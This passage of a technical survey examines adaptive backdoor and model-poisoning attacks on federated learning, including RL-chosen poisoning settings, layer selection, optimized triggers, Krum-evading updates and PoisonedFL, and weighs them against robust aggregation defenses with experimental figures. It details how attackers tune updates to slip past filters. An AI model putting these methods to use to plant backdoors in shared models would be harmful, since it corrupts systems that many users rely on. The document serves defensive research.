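Bounding the bias doesn't prevent backdoors, because it limits how far malicious clients can move the average but not what the change does. HiDRA pushes against the honest average, but an attacker could instead push by the same amount towards a backdoored model. If that model is at a distance of 9 and the attackers can shift the average by 0.9 each round, they can reach it in ten rounds, provided honest training doesn't undo the shifts. Choudhary and colleagues did not test backdoors, but they believe their approach could be adapted to them.

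Rules with stronger guarantees stopped the fixed backdoor attacks that Lee and colleagues tried. On images of digits and clothing, model replacement and DBA succeeded 3% to 14% of the time under RandEigen, compared with 20% to 35% without a defense. Filtering in blocks worked about as well. In the text model, the success rate of a backdoor planted through word representations fell from 100% to 6.6%.

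In the examples that Lee and colleagues plot, the malicious updates were far larger than the honest ones, which makes them easy for a filter to find. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might succeed without biasing any single step by much, and their guarantee does not cover such attacks. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) describes an attack of this kind. The malicious client trains on a mixture of a harmful objective and one that makes its update look ordinary, and adjusts the balance using feedback from the aggregation. Against nine robust rules, this raised the attack success rate by 47% on average. Spectral filtering should be vulnerable to the same approach, since it is not designed to remove updates that add little variance.

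## How do adaptive attackers plant backdoors?

Adaptive attackers can adjust the attack's settings, the trigger or the update itself during training to get a backdoor past a robust aggregation rule. Some respond to that rule, while others respond only to the current shared model.

### A policy that chooses the settings

Li and colleagues describe a backdoor attack as a Markov decision process, an approach that two of them had used in 2022 to ruin a model's accuracy. The state consists of the current shared model and the malicious clients that the server has sampled. The action is the set of updates those clients send. The reward depends on the model $\hat w_{t+1}$ that exists after the server has aggregated the updates and applied any post-training defense:

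$$r_t=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,F_{\text{main}}(\hat w_{t+1})+(1-\lambda)\,F_{\text{backdoor}}(\hat w_{t+1})\big]$$

$F_{\text{main}}$ is the loss on ordinary inputs, $F_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The reward is zero in rounds without an attacker. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and one update leads to a main loss of 0.3 and a backdoor loss of 1.5, while another leads to 0.9 and 0.5. The rewards are −0.9 and −0.7, so the second update has the higher reward for that round, even though it harms the main task more.

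The attacker looks for a policy that maximizes the sum of all rewards, where a reward $t$ rounds ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 rounds ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

Because the reward comes after aggregation, the attacker doesn't have to design a separate attack for each aggregation rule. If Krum rejects an update, the backdoor loss stays high and the policy receives a poor reward, so it learns to send updates that Krum selects. Likewise, the policy receives a poor reward when pruning removes the backdoor, even if the backdoor worked perfectly beforehand.

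As in the 2022 attack, the attackers train the policy in a simulator built from their own data and their knowledge of the system, then use the trained policy in the real run.

The policy again controls only a few settings, this time in a two-step procedure. In the first step, the attackers train on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples, and the policy chooses the poison ratio, the batch size, the number of training steps and the learning rate. In the second, they compare the resulting update $\tilde\Delta$ with the update $\Delta$ that clean data would have produced. They take the parameters on which the two differ most and change each of them to

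$$\tilde\Delta_j-\beta\,(\tilde\Delta_j-\Delta_j)$$

The policy chooses $\beta$ and the share of parameters to change. If the poisoned value is 0.5, the clean value is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the attackers send 0.3. This makes the update less conspicuous but weakens the backdoor, and the policy learns to balance the two effects. The procedure resembles earlier hand-designed attacks, except that the settings depend on the state of training. The policy's only inputs are the last two hidden layers of the model and the number of sampled attackers, and all attackers in a round take the same action. The trigger and its label stay fixed.

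Under Krum and the median, the attack reached about 100% backdoor accuracy within 100 rounds and stayed there, though only about 42 of those rounds would have included an attacker. It was usually faster under Krum. Norm bounding slowed the attack, but backdoor accuracy still reached about 100% after 220 rounds. The attack also got past neuron clipping and pruning. In the durability test, which used plain averaging, backdoor accuracy was still 80% 200 rounds after the last attack.

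Li and colleagues still set $\lambda$ by hand, with different values for Krum and the median, so they did part of the adaptation to the aggregation rule themselves. When they set it to zero, the backdoor became stronger but main-task accuracy fell considerably. The attack's two steps have separate policies, and the results also depended on how these were trained. Under Krum, training them in turn produced nearly 100% backdoor accuracy, while training them together for the same time produced about 80%. All clients also had similar data, which makes a simulator built from the attackers' own data more accurate than it would be with non-IID data.

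### Choosing which layers to poison

*POLAR* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning for a narrower task, choosing which layers to backdoor. The attacker trains one clean and one backdoored model from the current shared model, then builds its update from layers of both. Using fewer backdoored layers makes the update look more ordinary. For example, if the two models differ by a distance of 1 in each of 20 layers, they are about 4.5 apart overall, but a mixture with only five backdoored layers is about 2.2 from the clean model.

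The difficulty is choosing the layers. Twenty layers allow over a million combinations, and the value of one layer may depend on which others the attacker includes. POLAR gives each layer $l$ a probability $p_l$ of selection, draws a batch of random combinations, and tests each one. The reward for a combination $S$ is

$$r(S)=\text{success rate of the mixed model}-\text{success rate of the fully backdoored model}$$

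If the fully backdoored model succeeds on 90% of triggered inputs, a mixture that succeeds on 88% has a reward of −0.02, and one that succeeds on 40% has a reward of −0.50. The attacker adjusts the probabilities to favour combinations with higher rewards, and an added penalty lowers the probability of selecting any layer. The probabilities carry over to the next round.

In POLAR's published algorithm, the reward comes from the attacker's own mixed model before the server aggregates, although Yu and colleagues describe this as learning from the aggregator's feedback. The defense affects the attacker's choice only indirectly, through the shared model the attacker receives next. POLAR therefore adapts to the model and relies on the general penalty on layers to get past whatever rule the server uses.

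The table gives attack success rates in percent with non-IID data, averaged over the last ten rounds. It compares POLAR with two other attacks. One uses a fixed trigger and poisons the whole model. The other, LP Attack, poisons selected layers like POLAR, but chooses them by a fixed procedure. ResNet18 and VGG19 are image networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the third model is a small network trained on pictures of clothing.

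| Defense and model | Whole model | LP Attack | POLAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi-Krum, ResNet18 | 3.6 | 87.9 | 91.2 |
| Multi-Krum, VGG19 | 7.3 | 41.5 | 83.4 |
| Multi-Krum, clothing | 0.1 | 77.9 | 76.7 |
| FLAME, ResNet18 | 7.6 | 93.0 | 92.7 |
| FLAME, VGG19 | 8.3 | 59.6 | 75.8 |
| FLAME, clothing | 0.1 | 75.7 | 78.6 |
| Robust learning rate, ResNet18 | 59.8 | 80.6 | 90.6 |
| Robust learning rate, VGG19 | 73.5 | 67.3 | 89.2 |
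| Robust learning rate, clothing | 16.3 | 0.0 | 11.6 |

Most of the gain under Multi-Krum and FLAME comes from poisoning only some of the layers, which LP Attack already does without learning which ones to poison. POLAR's learned choice of layers made the most difference on VGG19, but it also lowered main-task accuracy there under FLAME, to 51.8% compared with 63.5% for LP Attack.

The method still depends on settings chosen by hand. Doubling the penalty cut the success rate against the robust learning rate defense from 90.6% to 37.8%, and halving the number of combinations tested at a time cut it to 46.9%. Yu and colleagues nevertheless call the method robust to moderate changes in these settings.

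### Triggers fitted to the shared model

An attacker can also leave the update fairly ordinary and redesign the trigger. The attacker looks for a pattern that the current model already tends to associate with the chosen label, so that the poisoned updates need to change the model less.

Earlier attacks of this kind optimized the trigger on the attacker's own model, where it worked much better than on the shared one. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of F3BA, whose trigger worked on every input to the malicious client's model but on fewer than 20% of inputs to the shared model in the first few rounds. The trigger did worse on the shared model because honest updates and the server's defense had undone much of the attacker's work.

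A3FL attackers can't predict what honest clients will send or how the server will combine it. They prepare for a worse case instead, in which someone who knows the trigger trains the model to ignore it. If $q$ is the trigger, $x\oplus q$ an input with the trigger added, $y$ its true label and $y^*$ the attacker's label, the attacker solves

$$\min_q\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(w_t;\,x\oplus q,\,y^*)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(w'_t;\,x\oplus q,\,y^*)\big]$$

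$$w'_t=\arg\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(w;\,x\oplus q,\,y)\big]$$

The model $w'_t$ is a copy of the shared model that the attacker trains to give triggered inputs their correct labels. In practice, the attacker alternates between improving the trigger against both models and training the copy a little further. The attacker then poisons its data with the finished trigger and trains as usual.

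Suppose one trigger has a loss of 0.1 on the current model and 3.0 on the copy, while another has 0.3 and 0.8. With $\lambda=1$, the totals are 3.1 and 1.1, so the attacker picks the second trigger. It works slightly worse on the current model but should be harder to unlearn. With $\lambda=0$, the attacker would pick the first.

Zhang and colleagues tested A3FL on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. With one compromised client and norm clipping, A3FL's attack success rate was 99.75%, while the best of four rival attacks reached 13.9%. With five compromised clients, its success rate was still above 80% 1,000 rounds after the attack stopped. Main-task accuracy hardly changed.

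It is less clear that preparing for unlearning explains these results. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on $w'_t$, including setting it to zero, the success rate under norm clipping changed by only 0.5%. The weight mattered more under a stronger defense, but only with five or fewer compromised clients. Fitting the trigger to the current shared model seems to account for most of the success during the attack, although simulated unlearning might still help the backdoor last.

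IBA, another attack from 2023, also fits the trigger to the shared model. Dao and colleagues write that malicious clients in IBA train a trigger generator until it works well enough on their own models. They add that this training could delay communication with the server, and that both IBA and A3FL require the malicious clients to coordinate on a single trigger.

### How much of the success is a backdoor

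A3FL's result with one compromised client is surprising because that client could not have changed the model much. The attack lasted 100 rounds and the server sampled a tenth of the clients in each round, so the client would have taken part in only about ten, with clipped updates.

The benchmark by Dao and colleagues offers an explanation. They found that optimized triggers already succeeded on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 images before any poisoning. They conclude that these triggers act as universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that make an untampered model misclassify many different inputs.

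If a trigger works on 60% of inputs before poisoning and on 100% afterwards, poisoning contributed at most 40 percentage points. An aggregation rule could at best prevent that increase. To prevent the rest, the server would have to make the model less sensitive to small patterns.

Multi-Krum's detection rates support this explanation. In the benchmark, it removed a similar share of the malicious updates from each attack (83.0% for the fixed-trigger attack, 84.5% for A3FL and 81.8% for IBA), yet the attack success rates were 12.2%, 60.5% and 100%. The triggers must account for most of this difference, either because they worked without poisoning or because a few poisoned updates were enough.

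The 60% figure is the maximum for one dataset and does not hold for every optimized trigger. A3FL did poorly under Krum even with poisoning. On the small greyscale handwriting images, where a trigger has less room to imitate natural features, A3FL reached 60.1% under plain averaging, slightly below the fixed trigger's 65.2%.

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) provides a further check in decentralized federated learning, where there is no server. Each client exchanges models with its neighbours and applies the defense itself. The main set-up had 20 clients, three of them malicious, and each client had ten neighbours. The table gives IBA's success rate in percent for four of the 13 defenses tested, measured on the honest client with the highest rate.

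| Defense | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | Traffic signs, IID | Traffic signs, non-IID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Norm clipping | 78.5 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.0 | 87.0 | 66.7 | 66.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 77.5 | 79.3 | 4.6 | 84.1 |
| FLAME | 87.4 | 88.2 | 10.0 | 67.9 |

On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded at least 67.7% of the time against all 13 defenses. Bouchiha and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the dataset that the trigger exploits regardless of the aggregation rule. But on traffic signs with IID data, six defenses, including Multi-Krum and FLAME, kept IBA's success rate to 10% or less. The trigger must have depended largely on poisoning there, because rejecting malicious updates could not otherwise have reduced its success so much.

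The aggregation rule therefore matters on some tasks but hardly at all on others. With non-IID traffic signs, only three of the 13 defenses kept IBA below 50%. These figures are for the worst-affected client, so they overstate the effect on a typical one.

A defense can also examine how models represent inputs internally, rather than the size and direction of updates. *Defending the Edge* (2025) reports that one such defense, FeRA, cut A3FL's success rate from 92.5% to 1.3%. The paper argues that triggered inputs still differ from genuine members of the target class, however well the attacker has optimized the trigger, and that this difference shows in the model's internal representations.

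### Updates fitted to Krum

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can train the update directly to pass it. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) proposes such an attack, Krum-Proxy, for an attacker who knows the server uses Krum or Multi-Krum but can't see the honest updates.

The attacker needs honest updates to calculate a Krum score, so it produces substitutes by training several clean models on parts of its own data. It varies the training conditions to imitate the differences between honest clients. It then estimates the Krum score of any candidate update by averaging the squared distances to the closest substitutes.

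Suppose the references for one parameter are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and the attacker uses the two closest to the candidate value. For a candidate of 1.5, the squared distances to these two are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. For 1.3, the average is 0.05. Lowering the estimated score therefore moves the update towards the references, while training on triggered examples may pull it back towards 1.5.

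The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains only the backdoor. In the second, it continues training with a combined objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2\big(\lVert\Delta\rVert-\lVert\Delta_{\text{clean}}\rVert\big)^2+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{Krum}}+\lambda_4\lVert\Delta-\Delta_{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2$$

The terms measure the error on ordinary and triggered examples, the difference in length from a clean update, the estimated Krum score, and the distance from a blend of the two references with the best scores. If the result is still too far from the best reference, the attacker moves it closer, and then adjusts its length to match a typical reference. Constrain-and-scale also penalizes unusual updates, but here the penalty approximates the rule's calculation.

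The main experiment used CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and ten clients per round, three of them malicious. The table gives the final attack success rate, with main-task accuracy in brackets, both in percent.

| Rule | Scaled update | Constrain-and-scale | Krum-Proxy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain averaging | 98.5 (92.2) | 100 (92.7) | 95.6 (94.4) |
| Krum | 7.9 (84.0) | 76.0 (71.3) | 100 (91.8) |
| Multi-Krum | 5.4 (94.4) | 99.5 (93.0) | 99.7 (93.1) |

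Under Krum, the final-round figures exaggerate Krum-Proxy's advantage over the older constrain-and-scale attack. Once each attack was established, the average success rate was 98.6% for Krum-Proxy and 92.2% for constrain-and-scale. The attacks differed more in stability, with success rates above 90% in 63 rounds for Krum-Proxy and 24 for constrain-and-scale. Under Multi-Krum, constrain-and-scale did almost as well.

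Subramanian and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see which mattered. Without the estimated Krum score in the objective, the average success rate under Krum fell only from 88.1% to 86.2%, though main-task accuracy collapsed more often. Using a single reference instead of several cut the success rate to 76.1%. Approximating the honest updates realistically therefore raised the success rate more than imitating Krum's formula did.

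Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of the 100 rounds. Three of the ten updates were malicious, so random selection would have picked one in about 30 rounds. The attack therefore made a malicious update about as likely to be selected as an honest one. That is enough to plant a backdoor, because Krum adopts the selected update in full.

Krum-Proxy also reached 97.7% under the trimmed mean, though Subramanian and colleagues had not designed it for that rule. This is less surprising, since simple unscaled attacks over many rounds also get past the trimmed mean. The comparison does not include a simple unscaled attack under Krum, which stopped a fixed, unscaled trigger in the benchmark. Including one would have shown the gain from adaptation more clearly than a scaled update, which Krum was built to reject.

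### Distance from the honest updates

Krum-Proxy works by keeping the malicious update close to the honest ones. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, build a general theory of backdoors on this distance. They define the deviation $\delta$ of an attack as the distance between the average update that honest clients would be expected to send and the average that malicious clients would be expected to send. With $N$ clients, $m$ of them malicious,

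$$\delta=\Big\lVert\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N-m}\sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_k\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{\text{malicious}}\Delta_k\Big]\ \Big\rVert$$

The theory divides defenses into two types. Robust aggregation and outlier detection work best against large deviations, because an update far from the majority is easy to reject or limit. Removal defenses, such as fine-tuning the aggregated model on clean data, work best against small deviations, because a backdoor that barely changed the model takes little training to undo. Removing a deeply embedded backdoor may ruin main-task accuracy.

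Suppose a defense of the first type stops every backdoor with a deviation above $\delta_1$, and a removal defense stops every backdoor with a deviation below $\delta_2$. If a server uses only the first type, backdoors with deviations below $\delta_1$ can survive. If it uses only removal, those with deviations above $\delta_2$ can. If it uses both, a backdoor can still survive in the gap between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$, such as one with a deviation of 4 when $\delta_1=5$ and $\delta_2=3$. The gap closes if $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$, which is why Fenaux and colleagues recommend combining the two types.

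This helps explain why attackers aim for moderate deviations, but the supporting arguments are informal and fit some rules better than others. Norm clipping only shortens long updates, so if an update of length $M$ can plant a backdoor, one ten times as long in the same direction can too, and there is no $\delta_1$ above which the backdoor fails. Deviation also doesn't measure direction, so two updates at the same distance from the honest average may differ in whether they contain a backdoor and whether an angle-based filter accepts them.

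### Attackers who see every honest update

Fenaux and colleagues tested their theory with full-information attackers, whose method depends on the kind of defense.

Adaptive attackers respond to norm clipping by scaling each malicious update to exactly the permitted length. To counter removal defenses, they scale updates up so that undoing the change would also damage the main task.

Against Krum, they start from the average malicious update $\Delta_m$ and move towards the honest average $\bar\Delta$ until Krum would select the result:

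$$\Delta_{\text{mal}}=\alpha\,\Delta_m+(1-\alpha)\,\bar\Delta$$

They simulate Krum's choice to find the largest $\alpha$ that works. In the earlier example with a million parameters and an honest standard deviation of 0.14 on each, Krum accepts a lone attacker's update up to about 140 from the honest average. If the backdoored update is 200 away, $\alpha$ can be 0.7. The shared model then moves 70% of the way from the honest result to the backdoored one in a single round.

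Median-of-means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages for each parameter. Attackers defeat it by sending updates far larger than any honest one, without trying to hide them. Suppose five groups would have had averages of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and attackers drag the groups at 1.0 and 1.2 far below the others. The median falls from 1.0 to 0.8. This change is small, but similar changes to every parameter add up to a large one. This is another case where a defense of the first type fails against a very large deviation.

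FLAME requires a more careful attack, since it filters by direction, clips by length and adds noise. The attackers train on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\frac{a}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big(1-\cos(w,w_c)\big)+b\,\max(0,\ \ell-\lVert\Delta\rVert)^2$$

where $C$ is the set of honest models that FLAME's clustering accepts, $\ell$ is a target length, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The second term keeps the malicious model in line with the accepted ones. The third penalizes updates that are too short. With $\ell=1.05$, an update of length 0.4 has a penalty of $0.42\,b$ and one of length 1.05 has none. An attacker who used less than the permitted length would make it easier for the noise to drown out the backdoor.

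Multi-Metrics combines three measures of the distance between pairs of models into a score for each update, and keeps the 30% of updates with the lowest scores. The attackers train their updates to lower their own scores and raise those of honest clients. With 20 clients, the server keeps six updates, so if four malicious updates are accepted, they make up two thirds of those kept. Fenaux and colleagues also point out that Multi-Metrics weights accepted updates by the amount of data each client reports, so an attacker whose update is accepted can gain influence by overstating that amount.

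The table shows how many of the 20 clients had to be malicious to break each defense on CIFAR-10. Results are in percent. CSFT, a removal defense, fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset.

| Defense | Malicious clients needed | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy | Success rate with eight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 99.6 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 100.0 |
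| Krum | 1 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 100.0 |
| CSFT | 1 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 98.7 |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8 | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9 | 76.2 | 99.3 |

One malicious client, 5% of all clients, achieved almost the same success rate under Krum as with no defense. Two attackers were much less successful against FLAME, where the backdoor still failed on nearly half of the triggered inputs.

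The number of malicious clients needed to break a defense also depends on the data. On non-IID CIFAR-10, it took four to break FLAME and two to break Multi-Metrics. On handwritten digits, it took eight of the 20 clients to break FLAME and four to break Multi-Metrics. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the smaller network used for digits leaves less room to hide a backdoor. Krum failed against a single attacker in every case.

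Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defenses but tested them on only seven, including a more elaborate version of median-of-means that did no better than the original. They expect the attacks on the other six to work because those defenses rely on similar principles or contain a part the team had already broken. Four of the six are outlier detectors from 2025 that look for signs such as unusually active neurons or unusual behaviour when the server makes a model unlearn its main task. Passing those tests may be harder than staying close to the honest average, so the attacks on these detectors still need to be tested.

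## How much must an adaptive attacker know and control?

Some attacks require much less knowledge than those of Fenaux and colleagues, whose attackers saw every honest update. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes PoisonedFL, which requires no knowledge of the aggregation rule or of any honest update. In Mouri and colleagues' XFED attack, the malicious clients don't even communicate with one another.

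The table runs from the most demanding assumptions to the least.

| Attack | Aim | Aggregation rule | Honest updates | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Fang and colleagues, full-information version | Lower accuracy | Known | All visible | 20% |
| HiDRA, full-information version | Lower accuracy | Known | All visible | 5–20% |
| Fenaux and colleagues | Backdoor | Known | All visible | 5–40% |
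| Learned policy of Li, Sun and Zheng | Lower accuracy | Known | Estimated | Mainly 20% |
| Learned policy of Li and colleagues | Backdoor | Known | Estimated | 5% |
| Krum-Proxy | Backdoor | Known | Estimated | 30% |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum, as Mouri and colleagues tested them | Lower accuracy | Unknown | Estimated from the malicious clients' data | 20% |
| A3FL | Backdoor | Unknown | Not needed | 1% and more |
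| PoisonedFL | Lower accuracy | Unknown | Estimated from changes in the shared model | 17% |
| XFED | Lower accuracy | Unknown | Each client uses only its own data and the shared models | 1–30%, mainly 20% |

Most of the percentages are settings the experimenters chose, so they don't show how many clients each attack needs. Fenaux and colleagues instead looked for the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each defense. The 20% reported in the PoisonedFL paper is the ratio of 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, so fake clients make up 17% of the total.

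Li and colleagues assume attackers who know more than which aggregation rule the server uses. These attackers know the server's whole defense, how honest clients train, how many clients there are and what fraction the server samples. They also pool their data and tell one another how many of them the server has selected.

### When the attacker expects the wrong defense

Li and colleagues tested an attack in which some of this knowledge was wrong. The server used norm bounding, but the attackers built their simulator with plain averaging and no post-training defense. The backdoor failed, although the same attack had succeeded with the correct simulator.

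Li and colleagues explain that the wrong simulator does not limit updates, so the attackers learn an aggressive policy. Their updates then differ so much from honest ones that the real defense easily counters them. For example, an update of length 1.0 would move an average over ten clients by 0.1, but if the defense limits its length to 0.05, it moves the average by only 0.005.

The shortening of the update can't be the whole explanation, because an attacker who knew the bound couldn't get a longer update through either. But that attacker would have practised with small steps and chosen the poison ratio and the amount of training to suit them. An attacker who expects a few large steps to be enough probably chooses settings that work less well for many small steps.

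This is one wrong guess against one defense, but XFED shows a similar pattern. When Mouri and colleagues increased XFED's strength multiplier 25-fold, the accuracy loss it caused on handwritten digits fell from 79 percentage points to 2 under FLAME, and from 12.5 to 1.2 under Multi-Krum.

An attacker who is too cautious may lose less, since Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum still did some damage when the server used the median. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the defense should prepare for a strict one and keep adjusting the policy during the real training run. They leave the design of such an attack as an open problem.

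### Keeping the rule secret or changing it

If a wrong guess about the aggregation rule can ruin an attack, the server may gain from hiding the rule. Zhao and colleagues argue that hiding a fixed rule isn't enough, because malicious clients can try several attacks and see which works. They recommend that the server pick its rule at random each round from a secret list.

Let $\alpha_{i,j}$ be the damage that attack $i$ does under rule $j$. Against a known, fixed rule, the attacker simply uses the attack designed for it. If the server draws rule $j$ with probability $p_j$ and the attacker knows the list and the probabilities, the best the attacker can do is choose the attack with the highest average damage:

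$$\max_i\ \sum_j p_j\,\alpha_{i,j}$$

An attacker who doesn't know the list may choose a less damaging attack, so the expected damage is at most this amount. The following made-up numbers illustrate the argument.

| | Damage under Krum | Damage under the trimmed mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack designed for Krum | 10 | 2 |
| Attack designed for the trimmed mean | 1 | 6 |

If the attacker knows that the server always uses Krum, the damage is 10. If the server picks Krum or the trimmed mean with equal probability, the attack on Krum causes average damage of 6 and the other attack 3.5. An attacker who knows the list of rules therefore causes 6, while one who picks an attack at random causes 4.75. Keeping the list secret reduces the damage here, but a random draw from a known list is no better than always using the trimmed mean, which also limits the damage to 6.

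The server could do better by changing the probabilities. If it uses Krum with probability 4/13, both attacks do about 4.5 damage on average, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the list. Well-chosen probabilities can thus substitute for secrecy, although the server would need to know the damage figures to choose them.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a condition under which choosing the aggregation rule at random still moves the model in the right direction on average. Suppose an attack moves the model up to 0.3 in the wrong direction under some rules, but the other rules still move it at least 0.6 in the right direction. The server must then choose those other rules more than a third of the time.

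In the experiments, the server sampled a fifth of 200 clients per round, and 2.5% to 10% of all clients were malicious. The list of aggregation rules contained Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. A fixed rule did about as well as a random draw against attacks not tailored to the aggregation rule, such as *A Little Is Enough*. Drawing from a secret list limited the damage from rule-specific attacks better than using a known rule or drawing from a known list. This advantage persisted with 1,000 clients and at three levels of non-IID data.

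Another version did even better, but not only because of secrecy. The server also trained on a small trusted dataset and favoured the rules whose output most resembled the result of that training.

Zhao and colleagues rejected a fixed secret rule because an attacker could learn the server's behaviour during training, but they didn't test an attack that does this. They also measured only the loss of accuracy. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may not need to succeed in every round. If the server uses Krum in a quarter of rounds, an attacker whose updates pass Krum could still replace the shared model in some of them.

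### How many clients an attacker could control

Attackers need to control clients no matter how much they know. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that most experiments assume attackers control far too many. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks used 50 to 100 clients and made 20% to 50% of them malicious. Google's keyboard app, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

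Based on surveys and discussions with experts, Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that at most 0.1% of the clients in a large deployment would be malicious if the attacker only tampers with their data. They estimate 0.01% for attackers who write the updates themselves, because these attackers have to break into the software on each device.

Much of the argument is about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of infected devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. Buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying 20% would cost $5 billion. The attacker would also have to avoid malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Anyone with that much control over people's phones could instead steal passwords or commit advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit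 percentage of the phones, but could probably control the server too, and robust aggregation doesn't protect against a malicious server.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares in simulations with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, sampling 25 to 50 per round. They assumed that attackers knew the aggregation rule, and they designed stronger attacks in which the attacker trains the model to increase its error, then adjusts the length of the update to get past the rule. The table gives accuracy in percent under plain averaging.

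| Data | No attack | Tampered data, 0.1% malicious | Tampered updates, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. The last column doesn't support this well, since accuracy dropped by nine or ten points on two of the three datasets. They also say that a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, would be significant for a commercial service.

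The evidence for simple defenses is stronger. Under robust rules, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious, a hundred times the paper's estimate for tampered updates. Norm clipping protected the model about as well as more complicated rules. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also worked against attackers who tampered only with data.

Clipping helps because so few malicious clients rarely take part. If 0.01% of 34,000 clients are malicious, that is about three, and a server that samples 50 clients per round would include one of them roughly once in 200 rounds. A single update of unlimited length can still do serious damage, but if the server clips it to an ordinary length, it counts for only a fiftieth of that round's average.

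Robust rules are also less biased when there are fewer attackers. Malicious clients can shift the median by at most 0.32 standard deviations when they make up 20% of all clients, 0.013 at 1%, and about 0.0001 at 0.01%.

The study covers only untargeted attacks. Sun and colleagues' backdoor attack also weakened when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, but A3FL, which optimizes its trigger, got past norm clipping with one malicious client in 100. The study's accuracy results therefore don't establish how well simple defenses work against optimized triggers.

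### PoisonedFL: pushing in the same direction every round

PoisonedFL uses fake clients, which an attacker can run in software that imitates a phone, so the attacker doesn't have to break into real phones. The attacker's only source of information is the shared model, which the fake clients receive like any others.

Xie and colleagues argue that earlier attacks lose much of their effect because the direction of the malicious updates changes from round to round. They measured these changes for Fang and colleagues' attack on a model trained on handwritten digits with trimmed-mean aggregation. In the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the parameters changed direction between rounds, and the model's error was high. Later, more than 40% changed direction in each round, and the model recovered.

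Suppose an attacker moves a parameter by one unit per round and reverses direction 40% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, the parameter is typically only about 39 units from where it started, compared with 1,000 if the attacker never reversed.

In PoisonedFL, the attacker therefore picks a random direction for each parameter before the attack and keeps it to the end. The direction can be random because a neural network usually loses its accuracy if all its parameters move far enough from their trained values. In round $t$, every fake client sends

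$$\Delta_{\text{mal}}=\lambda_t\,(v_t\odot s)$$

where $s$ contains a $+1$ or $-1$ for each parameter, $v_t$ sets the relative sizes of the changes, and $\lambda_t$ sets the length of the update. The symbol $\odot$ means that the attacker multiplies the two vectors entry by entry.

The attacker adjusts $v_t$ and $\lambda_t$ by observing the shared model. To set $v_t$, it takes the model's last change, subtracts an estimate of its own contribution, and copies the relative sizes of the remaining parameter changes, so parameters that honest clients change a lot also receive large malicious changes. It sets $\lambda_t$, the length of the malicious update, in proportion to the length of the model's last change.

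The attacker also checks whether the server is accepting the updates by counting how many parameters moved in the chosen direction. If the attack had no effect on a model with 10,000 parameters, about 5,000 would have done so by chance, give or take 50. If 5,200 did, the attack is almost certainly working. If the number is close to 5,000, the server is probably rejecting the updates, and the attacker makes the next ones shorter. This check is a simple form of the feedback that Li and colleagues recommend, and it doesn't require the attacker to identify the defense. It might also help against a server that varies its rule, though Xie and colleagues did not test such a defense.

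PoisonedFL was tested on five datasets against plain averaging and eight defenses, with the server sampling 10% of the clients per round. It raised the model's error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the model ended up nearly as bad as random guessing, or worse. PoisonedFL did more damage than the rival attacks in most cases with a defense, even though five of the seven rivals had access to every honest update.

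A server could look for clients whose updates always have the same signs. Xie and colleagues tested such a defense and found that the attacker could evade it by flipping a small random part of $s$ each round, which weakened the attack only slightly.

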